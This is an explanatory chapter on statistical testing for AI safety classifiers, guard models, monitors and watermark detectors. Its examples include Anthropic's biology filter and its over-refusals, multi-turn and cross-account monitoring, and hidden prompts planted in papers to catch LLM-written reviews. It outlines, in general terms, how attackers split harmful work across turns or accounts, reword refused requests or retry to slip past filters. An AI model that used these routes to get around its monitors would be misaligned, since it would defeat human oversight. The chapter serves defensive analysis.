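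As with student essays, a low overall FPR can hide a high rate in one group. If 1% of a service's harmless traffic resembled the harder questions and the rest had an FPR of 0.05%, the overall rate would be only 0.31%, but expert chemists would lose a quarter of their answers. Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical material. In their experiments, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions while catching the same share of attacks.

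Misses also concentrate in particular subjects. *BioTIER* (2026) counts both errors on biology prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly accepted 14 prompts, six of them from a theme with only 12 prompts, and wrongly refused 33. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly accepted 20 and wrongly refused 28, so neither model made fewer errors of both kinds.

Language can matter as much as subject. Developers report that their guard models cover as many as 119 languages, but according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the training data for languages other than English relies substantially on machine translation from English.

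The cleanest evidence comes from Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They studied guards that check each action of an AI agent, such as sending an email or making a payment, before the agent carries it out. They started with 1,220 labelled actions and translated only the user's instruction, leaving the action, its history and its label unchanged. Any change in the verdict beyond a guard's normal random variation must therefore come from the translation. They tested 19 guards, though not every guard in every language. These are some of the changes in error rates relative to English, in percentage points:

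| Guard | FPR, German | TPR, German | FPR, Amharic | TPR, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +4.7 | 0.0 | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −0.7 | −3.1 | −1.4 | −7.4 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | −7.6 | −0.9 | −3.8 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters lost a significant amount of TPR, but several with at least 12 billion blocked more harmless actions. An operator who tested only in English would miss both problems. Gemini gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the user's instruction, which explains its zeros.

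The effect was also uneven across instructions, which the averages hide. Translating one instruction into Turkish raised the share of its associated actions blocked by a guard called TS-Guard from 12% to 92%. The 1,220 actions came from only 58 instructions, so they provide less independent evidence about language than 1,220 unrelated actions would.

A developer also can't assume that English is always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harmful requests without separate guards. Of 61 combinations of model and settings, 22 complied with them most often in English.

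Unreliable labels make small differences between languages hard to measure. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) cites an English benchmark that labels "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful, so a guard that sensibly allows the joke is scored as missing a harmful prompt. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived labeling rules from local regulations in 13 language settings and had five language models apply them. People agreed with the resulting labels 81.6% of the time. With that much disagreement, the benchmark can hardly distinguish an FPR of 1% from one of 2%.

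### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it believed that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and the company's classifiers could not yet reliably distinguish such work from ordinary biology. It therefore chose a very broad filter. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer most biology and chemistry requests in Fable's place, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Across all subjects, the new safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

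Biologists could not rely on that average. In Fable's first days, a pseudonymous tester gave it 15 exam questions from each of eight subjects. According to the *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the filter blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology and none in mathematics. If the questions were a random sample, then with 95% confidence the true block rate would be at least 82% for high-school biology, and it could be as high as 18% for mathematics. The tester also concluded that the filter blocks school biology more often than virology, but a gap of four questions could easily be chance.

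*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, run in July. Fable refused 17.4% of 1,273 medical licensing questions and 99.4% of 1,122 cases that asked for the diagnosis of a rare disease. Opus 4.8 refused 0.4% of the licensing questions and none of the rare disease cases. Rewording the diagnosis request in more neutral terms got Fable to answer only 9.3% of the cases it had refused.

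Okonkwo and colleagues were surprised that the filter reached so far beyond dangerous research and that no other model took over. The launch post had already announced that most biology requests would trigger the filter. The lack of a fallback probably comes from the way they connected to the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that fallback is automatic in the company's apps, but developers who use the programming interface must set it up themselves. Until they do, a flag produces a refusal.

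A blocked question about natural selection is a correct flag if H1 is "this request concerns biology", but a false alarm if H1 is "this request could help someone build a weapon". Anthropic used the first hypothesis as a temporary substitute for the second, and called such blocks false positives.

On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Students and patients can now ask Fable most ordinary questions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

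The announcement gives no miss rate, only a statement that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the launch lists robustness tests of the cybersecurity safeguards but none of the biology filter.

Without a miss rate, we can't tell from the 85% reduction in fallbacks whether the filter improved. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks, ten of them for harmful requests, and the new one causes 150. The reduction is 85% whether those 150 include all ten harmful requests or only two. Raising the threshold on the old classifier would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would also have missed more harmful requests. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at distinguishing benign from dual-use requests, and retraining on more detailed rules makes this plausible. To confirm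 it, an outsider would need the TPR of both versions on the same harmful requests.

Anthropic has published such a comparison before. When Sharma and colleagues improved their prototype, refusals fell from about 44% of traffic to 1.74%, and fewer of the red-teamers' recorded attacks succeeded. The company may have good reasons not to describe the methods people use to attack a biology filter, but publishing a single rate would reveal little about those methods.

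### What to do with a flag

A refusal is only one possible response, and each response has different costs:

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Effect on a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Blocks this attempt, but the user can try again |
| Fallback | A weaker answer | Limits the help to what the weaker model can give |
| Escalation to a stronger classifier | A short delay | Depends on the second classifier |
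| Human review | A delay, or a loss of privacy | Often comes after the answer |

The best threshold depends on how much the response inconveniences harmless users and how much harm it averts. The Bayes rule above assumed that a flag prevents all the harm. If it prevents only some, the last term in the formula should be the harm averted. Suppose a fallback inconveniences a harmless user a tenth as much as a refusal and averts half the harm. The threshold on the likelihood ratio then falls from 10 to 2. In the bell-curve example, the TPR rises from 44% to 74% and the FPR from 1.6% to 9%. A response that inconveniences harmless users less lets the designer flag many more cases, which is how Anthropic could launch Fable with such a broad filter.

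Fallback works only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, so the developer has to reconsider the choice of fallback with each release. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5* says that Opus 5 answers biology questions with safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. The more capable Opus 5.5 has a filter like Fable's and falls back to Opus 5. On both models, Anthropic refuses outright any attempt to extract the model's private reasoning.

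A fallback can also affect the user beyond one weaker answer. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the flag may come from a file or web page that the user didn't write. If the biology filter stops a request before any output, Anthropic still charges for it to deter coordinated attacks. The company justifies this by saying false positives are rarest in biology and two other categories, but it gives no figures.

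The designer must also decide whether to tell the user about a flag. At launch, Fable's safeguard against helping to build rival AI systems was invisible. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and have very few false positives. Within days, Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the fallback visible. Hiding the response gives attackers less to learn from, but harmless users cannot object to a flag they never see, so the developer loses one way of finding false alarms.

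Escalation uses more computation on the doubtful cases, as in the cascade of Constitutional Classifiers++. Human review can go further, because a reviewer can look at the whole account, but its capacity is small. At five minutes per flag, the 595 flags from a million exchanges would take about 50 hours to review. A service with 100 million exchanges a day would need around 620 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, or more than 10,000 if the FPR were 1%.

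Review improves precision. If reviewers correctly confirm 90% of the true flags and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, 86 true and 25 false flags remain, and precision rises from 16% to 77%. That level of precision might justify a warning or a closer look at an account, though probably not a report to the police. Review also reduces the overall TPR from 95% to about 86%, so to prevent harm, a service should block the answer first and use the review to decide what happens to the user.

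Some developers also gather evidence about the user before any flag. Anthropic considers "account trust signals" and lets life-science organizations apply for verification, which gives them less restrictive filters. This evidence changes the base rate in the Bayes rule. If only one exchange in a million from verified laboratories is harmful, the threshold on the likelihood ratio rises from 10 to 1,000, and far fewer of their harmless requests trigger a flag. An attacker who steals a verified account also benefits from the higher threshold.

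## Testing again and again: conversations, streams and large volumes

The textbook test takes a fixed sample and gives one verdict. A deployed filter runs again with every token or turn, and for every user. Over repeated tests, several weak signs can add up to strong evidence, but there are also more chances for error. Attackers can also spread a harmful project over many exchanges that each look innocent.

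### Adding up evidence

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described a test that decides after every observation whether to stop. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of all observations so far and compares the product with two boundaries:

upper boundary = (1 − miss rate) / FPR

lower boundary = miss rate / (1 − FPR)

The test flags the case if the product reaches the upper boundary and keeps H0 if it falls to the lower one. If the product is still between the two, the test takes another observation.

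For an FPR of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, the boundaries are 90 and about 0.1. Suppose each turn of a conversation is three times as probable under H1 as under H0, and the turns are independent. The product is 81 after four turns and 243 after five, so the test flags the conversation at the fifth turn. If each turn is instead three times as probable under H0, the product is 1/27 after three turns, and the test stops without flagging the conversation.

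The upper boundary limits false alarms because any sequence that reaches it is at least 90 times as probable under H1 as under H0. The TPR is therefore at least 90 times the FPR. Since the TPR is at most 1, the FPR is at most 1/90.

A sequential test saves data by stopping early. If a signal raises the mean of a bell curve by half a standard deviation, a fixed-size test needs 53 readings to achieve these error rates. By Wald's approximations, the sequential test needs an average of about 31 when the signal is present and 18 when it is absent. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* reports that sequential testing typically reduces the number of readings by a factor of two to three. When the readings are independent and come from one of two known distributions, no test with the same error rates needs fewer on average.

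Conversation turns are not independent, because users respond to what the model has just written and a topic can last for many turns. A novelist might mention poison in five consecutive messages. After the first, the other four are hardly more probable from a poisoner than from a novelist. The correct ratio for each turn compares its probabilities under the two hypotheses, given all earlier turns, and for those four messages it may be close to 1. If each message taken alone had a ratio of 3, multiplying the five ratios would count the same evidence five times.

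A model's replies within a conversation also depend on one another. *TAF-MED* (2026) reports 4,000 conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. If the turns were independent, 87% of conversations would contain an unsafe reply, but only 71.6% did. Unsafe replies cluster in the same conversations, partly because some models give more unsafe replies than others. A safe first answer is weak evidence that later ones will be safe. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), three models answered safely at high rates on the first turn, but the rate fell as low as 15% in longer conversations.

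Wald's test also assumes that the same hypothesis is true throughout. An attacker could open with small talk, and after three harmless turns the test would already have accepted H0. Engineers who expect a change partway through use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, so five suspicious turns in a row would raise an alarm whatever came before them. A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, so designers usually control the average time between false alarms instead of a single FPR.

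### Checking a watermark after every token

Someone watching a model write a text may want to test for a watermark after every token. Repeating an ordinary test this way raises the overall FPR. With a threshold of 1.96 on z, a single test has an FPR of 2.5%, but testing ten times at equal intervals gives about a 10% chance of flagging an unmarked text. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is certain eventually.

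Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, solve this with a running number M that starts at 1. M is an e-process if its expected value under H0 is at most 1 whenever the tester stops, even if they use the data to decide when to stop. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who bets against H0 at fair odds, since no rule for when to quit makes a fair game profitable on average. Under H0, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so a tester who flags the text when M reaches 100 has an FPR of at most 1%, however often they look.

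For the Gumbel-max watermark, the tester could multiply M by 2U at each token, where U is the number the key assigns to that token. This works because 2U averages 1 in unmarked text and more in watermarked text. Eight tokens in a row with U = 0.9 would raise M to 110 and trigger a flag, but a single token with U = 0.05 would then cut it to 11. The tester can do better by betting only part of M on each token and adjusting the stake based on the tokens already read. Su and colleagues recommend averaging two e-processes that use earlier tokens in different ways, which gives another e-process.

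In their experiments, only the e-processes kept the FPR under control when the tester checked after every token. Aaronson's rule sometimes missed fewer watermarks, but its guarantee holds only for a single check. The recommended e-process had roughly comparable power, and in some settings it beat every rule that adds up scores. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) develops a version that works without storing the statistics of all earlier tokens.

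The guarantee requires each U to be independent of the earlier ones, so the tester should skip repeated phrases, as in an ordinary watermark test. Jailbreak detection has a more basic problem, because an e-process requires a statistic whose average is bounded under every distribution in H0, and nobody can establish this for all legitimate conversations.

### Repeated attempts

The chance of getting past a filter grows with repeated attempts, just as it does with repeated draws from a model. If the filter catches 99% of attempts, an attacker has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one of 100 independent attempts past it. Real attempts are rarely independent. Resubmitting the same prompt doesn't help if the filter always gives it the same verdict. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, may succeed more often than the formula predicts.

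The service can also learn from repetition. If it closes an account at the third flag, the same attacker has only a 3% chance of getting an attempt through first (1 − 0.99³). But the attacker can open another account, and the rule also closes some harmless users' accounts. With an FPR of 0.05%, someone who has 1,000 harmless exchanges has a 39% chance of at least one flag and a 1.4% chance of three or more, if flags are independent. Flags are not independent for biologists whose ordinary work tends to trigger the filter, so a three-flag rule would close far more than 1.4% of their accounts.

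The same arithmetic weakens guarantees about models. If all we know is that a model has at least a 99% chance of answering safely at each turn, whatever came before, we can guarantee only about a 60% chance that it answers safely on all 50 turns of a conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens this bound by using the fact that safe conversations tend to stay safe. In tests on six models, actual safety was higher than the certified bounds.

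### Screening many documents

A university that checks 10,000 human-written essays at an FPR of 1% will falsely flag about 100 of them. If each flag can lead to a punishment, the university may prefer to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even one false flag in the whole collection. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the allowed rate by the number of tests. For the green-list watermark, with 65% of tokens green in marked text, the correction has this effect:

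| Rule for 10,000 essays | Threshold on z | TPR, 200 tokens | TPR, 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of 1% for each essay | 2.33 | 98% | >99.9% |
| Family-wise error rate of 1% | 4.75 | 30% | 90% |

If a flag only leads to a closer look, the university can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m. It flags the k texts with the smallest p-values, which keeps the false discovery rate at or below q if the tests are independent. With q = 5%, a university that flags 500 of 10,000 essays uses a p-value cutoff of 0.25%, whereas a Bonferroni correction at 5% sets the cutoff at 0.0005%. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) combines false discovery control with the e-process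 of Su and colleagues to search pools of 1,000 texts for watermarks while reading as few tokens as possible.

Sometimes the Bonferroni correction makes it impossible to flag anything. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) hide an instruction in a scientific paper, telling any language model to begin its review with an invented citation. The organizers draw the citation at random from 109,989 possibilities, so a human reviewer has at most a 1 in 109,989 chance of writing it by accident. With 10,000 reviews and a family-wise error rate of 1%, the Bonferroni threshold for each review is one in a million, so even a review that begins with the exact citation can't be flagged.

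Their alternative first counts the reviews that begin with any of the possible citations, before checking which citation belongs to which paper. Each of these reviews has a 1 in 109,989 chance of matching its own paper's citation by accident. If there are at most 1,099 of them, the chance of even one false match is below 1%, and the organizers can flag every match. If there are more, the method first discards some reviews or citations. This helps because people almost never open a review with one of these citations, so most of the 10,000 reviews carry no risk of a false match.

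The machine learning conference ICML used a related method in 2026. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that each paper contained a hidden request to include two phrases in the review, drawn from a list of 170,000. The organizers flagged 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models, and they rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. They calculated a family-wise error rate of 0.0001 for accidental matches. A reviewer could also have noticed the hidden text and quoted it as a warning, so someone read every flagged review. The miss rate is unknown. The trick was public for most of the review period, and anyone who knew about it could easily avoid it.

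### Harm that no single item contains

All these corrections assume that each item is either harmful or harmless by itself. This assumption can fail. Suppose someone wants to hide a secret number between 0 and 99. They write a random number in that range on one card. On a second card, they write the number they must add to the first to get the secret, starting again from 0 after 99. Whatever the secret is, each card alone is equally likely to show any number in the range. The likelihood ratio for either card is therefore 1, and no test on a single card can do better than guessing, even though the two cards together reveal the secret with certainty.

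Information is rarely split so perfectly in practice, but many ordinary facts have both harmful and harmless uses. A test that examines one response at a time must treat a fact the same way whether or not the user already has the other pieces. It must therefore either let a user collect every piece or block pieces for the many people who wanted only one.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore measure how much a set of responses teaches an adversary. If the adversary gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of p before reading the responses and p′ afterwards, the leakage is

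p′ · log(p′/p)

Using natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leakage of 1.98, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 gives only 0.02. Both rises are ninefold, but the formula multiplies by p′ because the second leaves the adversary almost as ignorant as before.

A defence can limit the expected leakage over a fixed number of questions, for example by randomly withholding some answers. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any such limit also makes the model less useful to harmless users, because they and adversaries benefit from the same information. The limit is also difficult to apply, because the defender needs a list of forbidden questions and some idea of what the adversary already knows. The guarantee no longer holds once the adversary asks more than the fixed number of questions, perhaps from a second account.

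Hypothesis testing can still express this kind of harm if H1 becomes "these exchanges together provide forbidden knowledge". The designer then has to decide which exchanges belong together.

### Testing whole conversations

The simplest choice is to group the exchanges in one conversation. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) computes a safety score after each turn and stops the conversation if the score falls to a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer collects n malicious conversations and records the first unsafe response in each. The method picks the least strict threshold that would have stopped at least (n + 1)γ of them in time. With probability at least γ, it then stops a new malicious conversation before the user sees an unsafe response.

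This guarantee requires the conversations to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new ones would not change their joint distribution, but the turns need not be independent. It limits misses, whereas the usual guarantee limits false alarms. With 15 conversations and γ = 95%, the method would have to stop 15.2 of the 15, so it can meet the guarantee only by stopping every conversation immediately, including harmless ones. With 60 conversations, it has to stop 58.

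When Zhang and colleagues let their system stop 5% of harmless conversations, 3–13% of attacks written by language models succeeded. With attack prompts written by people, 20% succeeded against an ordinary model and 47% against one that the researchers had instructed to be more compliant. These rates are high given how many harmless conversations the system stops. The guarantee also failed in some tests where the new attacks used strategies missing from the original collection. Attackers who adapt to the filter will also use new strategies.

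Conversation-level results need a check for length, because a score that accumulates over turns tends to be higher in longer conversations. If the harmful examples in a benchmark are longer than the harmless ones, a detector can do well just by counting turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found this length difference in one of its own evaluations and released a benchmark in which length does not depend on the label. The paper also measures time to detection and the FPR per session, which is the rate a user experiences.

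### Linking conversations and accounts

Someone can still spread a project over several conversations. *Magnet* (2026) finds that tests on single sessions fail in such cases, and recommends tracking what a user has obtained from the model over time instead of trying to infer intent from each session.

The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) also links different accounts. It scores each request and groups it with similar requests from other users. Once a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together. In simulated traffic, the monitor detected distributed cyberattacks about 30% earlier than a standard one. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of them across accounts. But its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and the simulations had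 only 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, probably far fewer than a real service has.

Brown and colleagues' monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic, because the language model rarely had to read a group. Checking every step of an agent's work with a second language model is much slower. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small classifier that reads the main model's activations at every token. The classifier reduced the system's maximum output of tokens per second by only 0.6%, although it needed an extra graphics processor. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless task records, it caught 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text.

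The loss of privacy is harder to reduce, because the company has to store conversations and connect them to a person, and others can then ask for them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests. A user's family can also learn about a flag. In *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, Moon (2026) reports that the company planned to tell parents with linked accounts when it banned their child for breaking its rules on violence.

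An account-level test needs different thresholds for different actions. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account for activity related to gun violence, but decided the case did not meet its higher threshold for telling the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Nobody has established whether a report would have prevented the attack. Jeong Ho-seon (2026), a lawyer writing for the South Korean news site iNews24, points out that a company in this position risks a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy claim if it reports.

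A lower threshold would expose more innocent people to the police. With 100 million users, a test that wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless accounts picks out about 10,000 people. A milder response is to answer later requests more cautiously, which OpenAI says ChatGPT will do when recent chats show signs of possible violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that, in the same announcement, OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many concerned a real threat.

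## When the true answer is a matter of degree

Every test so far has assumed that the correct answer is yes or no, even if nobody knows which. But if a student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to improve it, neither of them wrote the final text alone. Similarly, a chatbot that describes in general terms how car thieves work helps a potential thief, but less than one that explains how to start a particular car without its key. A tester can still force each case into one of two hypotheses, after deciding how much machine editing, or how much harm, counts as a yes.

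### Human text with machine edits

One way to handle mixed authorship is to add a third class. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, asked whether machine editing leaves the same traces as machine writing. Three open-weight models edited 1,000 human documents in response to 31 requests such as "Paraphrase this", producing 273,420 edited texts. Eight models also wrote about 40,000 texts from scratch. The researchers measured 14 features of each text's style, including lexical diversity (the number of different words divided by the total) and entropy (how evenly the text uses those words).

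Machine-written texts averaged about two standard deviations above human ones in lexical diversity and one above in entropy. Editing raised diversity only slightly and lowered entropy slightly, so edited text doesn't simply show a weaker version of the machine pattern. The paper also reports that the main effect of editing is a steep fall in the share of content words. That finding is doubtful, because its own breakdown shows the share barely changing or rising for all eight types of edit.

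A classifier that used only the 14 measures sorted texts into three classes:

| True class | Verdict "human" | Verdict "edited" | Verdict "machine-written" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 74.5% | 19.1% | 6.4% |
| Human, edited by AI | 31.9% | 62.6% | 5.5% |
| Machine-written | 5.0% | 5.8% | 89.2% |

When the classifier misclassified an edited text, it usually labeled it human. A school can turn the three verdicts (human, edited and machine-written) into a binary test in two ways. If it bans all AI help, it flags texts labeled edited or machine-written, which catches 95% of machine-written texts and 68% of edited ones but wrongly flags 25.5% of human ones. If it allows editing, it flags only texts labeled machine-written, which catches 89% of machine-written texts but wrongly flags 6.4% of human texts and 5.5% of edited ones. The same classifier's error rates therefore depend on whether the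 school allows editing.

The 14 measures of style leave out most of what is in a text, and a detector that uses more of it can catch more edited texts. Shan and colleagues also tested EditLens, a neural network that takes the words themselves as input. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, it caught 76% of edited texts, compared with 17.5% for the style measures. But the style measures were better at telling edited text from machine-written text, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.85.

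### How much editing, and where

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) scores how much a text has been edited instead of assigning it to a class. The training scores came from comparing edited texts with their human originals, using simple similarity measures checked against people's judgments. The model learned to predict these scores from the edited text alone, because a teacher or publisher seldom has the original.

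Shan and colleagues divided the EditLens scores, which run from 0 to 1, into three zones. They treated scores below 0.16 as human and scores above 0.63 as machine-written. The table shows where the edited texts fell. The first column gives the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the edited version, as a share of the longer version:

| Words changed | Zone "human" | Zone "edited" | Zone "machine-written" |
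|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 58% | 42% | under 1% |
| 20–40% | 14% | 83% | 3% |
| 40–60% | 5% | 78% | 18% |
| 60–80% | 1% | 60% | 39% |
| Over 80% | 3% | 50% | 47% |

Every text in the table was written by a human and then edited by a model, so a three-class evaluation would count any verdict outside the middle zone as an error. But "human" is a reasonable verdict for a text in which the model only corrected a few commas, and so is "machine-written" for one in which it replaced nearly every word. The share of texts in each zone also depends on which model did the editing. EditLens put 40% of the texts edited by a Llama model in the machine-written zone, but only 11.5% of those edited by GPT-OSS.

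A single score can hide what kind of editing took place. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, split it into two parts:

S = Q × M

Q is the scope, the share of words the editing affected. M is the intensity, the average size of the change to those words. If a model lightly rephrases 80% of an essay, with an intensity of 0.25, S is 0.2. If it only inserts a new conclusion that makes up 20% of the words, with an intensity of 1, S is also 0.2. A teacher might accept the first essay and reject the second.

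MixDetect estimates both quantities for every word. Its training labels come from aligning each edited text with its original. An unchanged word counts as unedited, an inserted word gets an intensity of 1, and a replacement word gets a higher intensity the more its meaning in context differs from that of the word it replaced. Deleted words get no label, so the method doesn't count cuts, even though cutting may be most of a good editor's work.

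On EditLens's test data, MixDetect had an AUROC of 0.885 for telling edited words from unedited ones. A version that predicted one combined score per word reached 0.945, so separating scope from intensity reduced accuracy somewhat. MixDetect also distinguished machine editing from human revision. The average S for 86 essays was 0.011 both before and after people revised them, compared with 0.594 for model-edited versions of the same essays. Bao and colleagues still warn against using the method as the sole basis for deciding academic misconduct cases.

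The score also doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the original text. When professional writers edited machine-written texts, S fell in 96.8% of cases, so a moderate score could belong to a human essay that a model polished or a machine essay that a person reworked. Because policies often treat these two cases differently, *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts texts into four classes by who created them and who edited them.

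Finding exact boundaries is harder still. *DAMASHA* (Sai Teja, Siva Gopala Krishna and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to mark the machine-written parts of mixed texts, including texts with misspellings and other disguises. The model labelled 98% of tokens correctly but found only 46% of the machine-written passages, even though a predicted passage counted as a match if it and the true passage shared at least 30% of their combined tokens. High accuracy per token therefore does not mean that a teacher can trust the highlighted passages.

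All these methods measure wording. A student can ask a chatbot for an argument and write it up without using any of the chatbot's sentences. When a student writes an essay in Spanish and has a model translate it, almost all the wording is the model's, though the ideas are the student's. So a school that wants to know who did the thinking can't tell from the share of edited words, however accurately a detector estimates it.

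Pictures present the same difficulty. Many phones use neural networks to merge several exposures and remove noise, so a model can have altered every pixel of a picture taken with a camera. Replacing one face in a crowd may alter less than 1% of the pixels but completely change what the picture appears to prove. Scope and intensity would both be poor guides here, because the important question is whether the edit changed the event that the picture shows.

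### The watermarked share of a text

With a watermark, the tester can ask a more exact question, because they know the statistic's distribution in unmarked text. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a share ε of the tokens in a mixed text still carry the signal, so each token's statistic follows the watermarked distribution with probability ε and the unmarked one otherwise.

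For the green-list watermark, no amount of text is enough to determine ε, the share of tokens that carry the watermark. Suppose the green list holds half the vocabulary and 57.5% of the tokens in a very long text are green. Half the tokens could carry a signal that makes 65% of them green, or a quarter could carry a stronger signal that makes 80% of them green. The signal's strength depends on the model's next-token probabilities, which the tester doesn't know, so any share from 15% to 100% fits the data. The ordinary binary test still works on this text because all those shares are above zero.

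The Gumbel-max watermark gives more away, because its statistic U is seldom close to 0 in marked text. In unmarked text, 10% of tokens have a U below 0.1. If only 6% do in the text under test, a first guess is that 60% of its tokens are unmarked and 40% are marked. That guess is too low, since a few marked tokens also have a small U. If 2% of the tokens in fully marked text fall below 0.1, the estimate becomes

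ε = (10% − 6%) / (10% − 2%) = 50%

The tester can obtain the 2% by watermarking the output of a similar open-weight model. With 1,000 tokens, this estimate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Li, Wen and colleagues reduce the error by using all the values of U instead of only the small ones. They prove that their estimate is close to the best possible when the text is long and the stand-in model is good enough. It still tends to understate the machine's contribution, because changing one token can also erase the signal in the tokens that follow it.

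*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses binary tests to find a guaranteed minimum share of tokens that carry the watermark signal. For every possible set of tokens, H0 is that no token in the set carries the signal. Suppose that, in a text of 100 tokens, the test rejects H0 for every set of more than 70. Then at most 70 tokens are unmarked, so at least 30 carry the signal. The method finds such a minimum for any passage, and all the minimums hold together with 95% confidence. A reader can therefore choose passages after seeing the results, which would invalidate an ordinary test.

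He and colleagues tried this on a report that mixed excerpts from a company's account of a database failure with watermarked analyses. The watermark signal survived in 36.8% of the report's tokens, and the method certified that at least 15.9% carried it. The method certified very little for short passages, at best 1.6% for any stretch of 128 tokens. When the researchers combined three passages totaling 1,868 tokens, it certified 36.1%, although 97.5% of those tokens carried the signal.

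Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, also start from binary tests. They test many overlapping stretches of a text and look for where the p-values suddenly drop towards zero or return to normal. So binary tests can help answer "how much" and "where" if we run many of them and combine the results.

### Between answering and refusing

A model that must either answer or refuse a request has the same problem as a school that must label an essay human-written or machine-written. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes two prompts that ask for the same electrical details for igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like a technical exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more threatening. The researchers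 blame training that taught the model to classify the user's intent. They argue that for dual-use subjects such as biology, this training makes developers choose between refusing many legitimate questions and sometimes giving out dangerous detail.

Their alternative judges the response. The model first learns from examples in which it answers fully, answers in general terms without usable instructions, or refuses and suggests something else. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward for each response:

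r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. A serious violation of the policy has an s of 0, and a minor one falls somewhere in between. With some invented scores, the rewards for answering a dual-use question might be:

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
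| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
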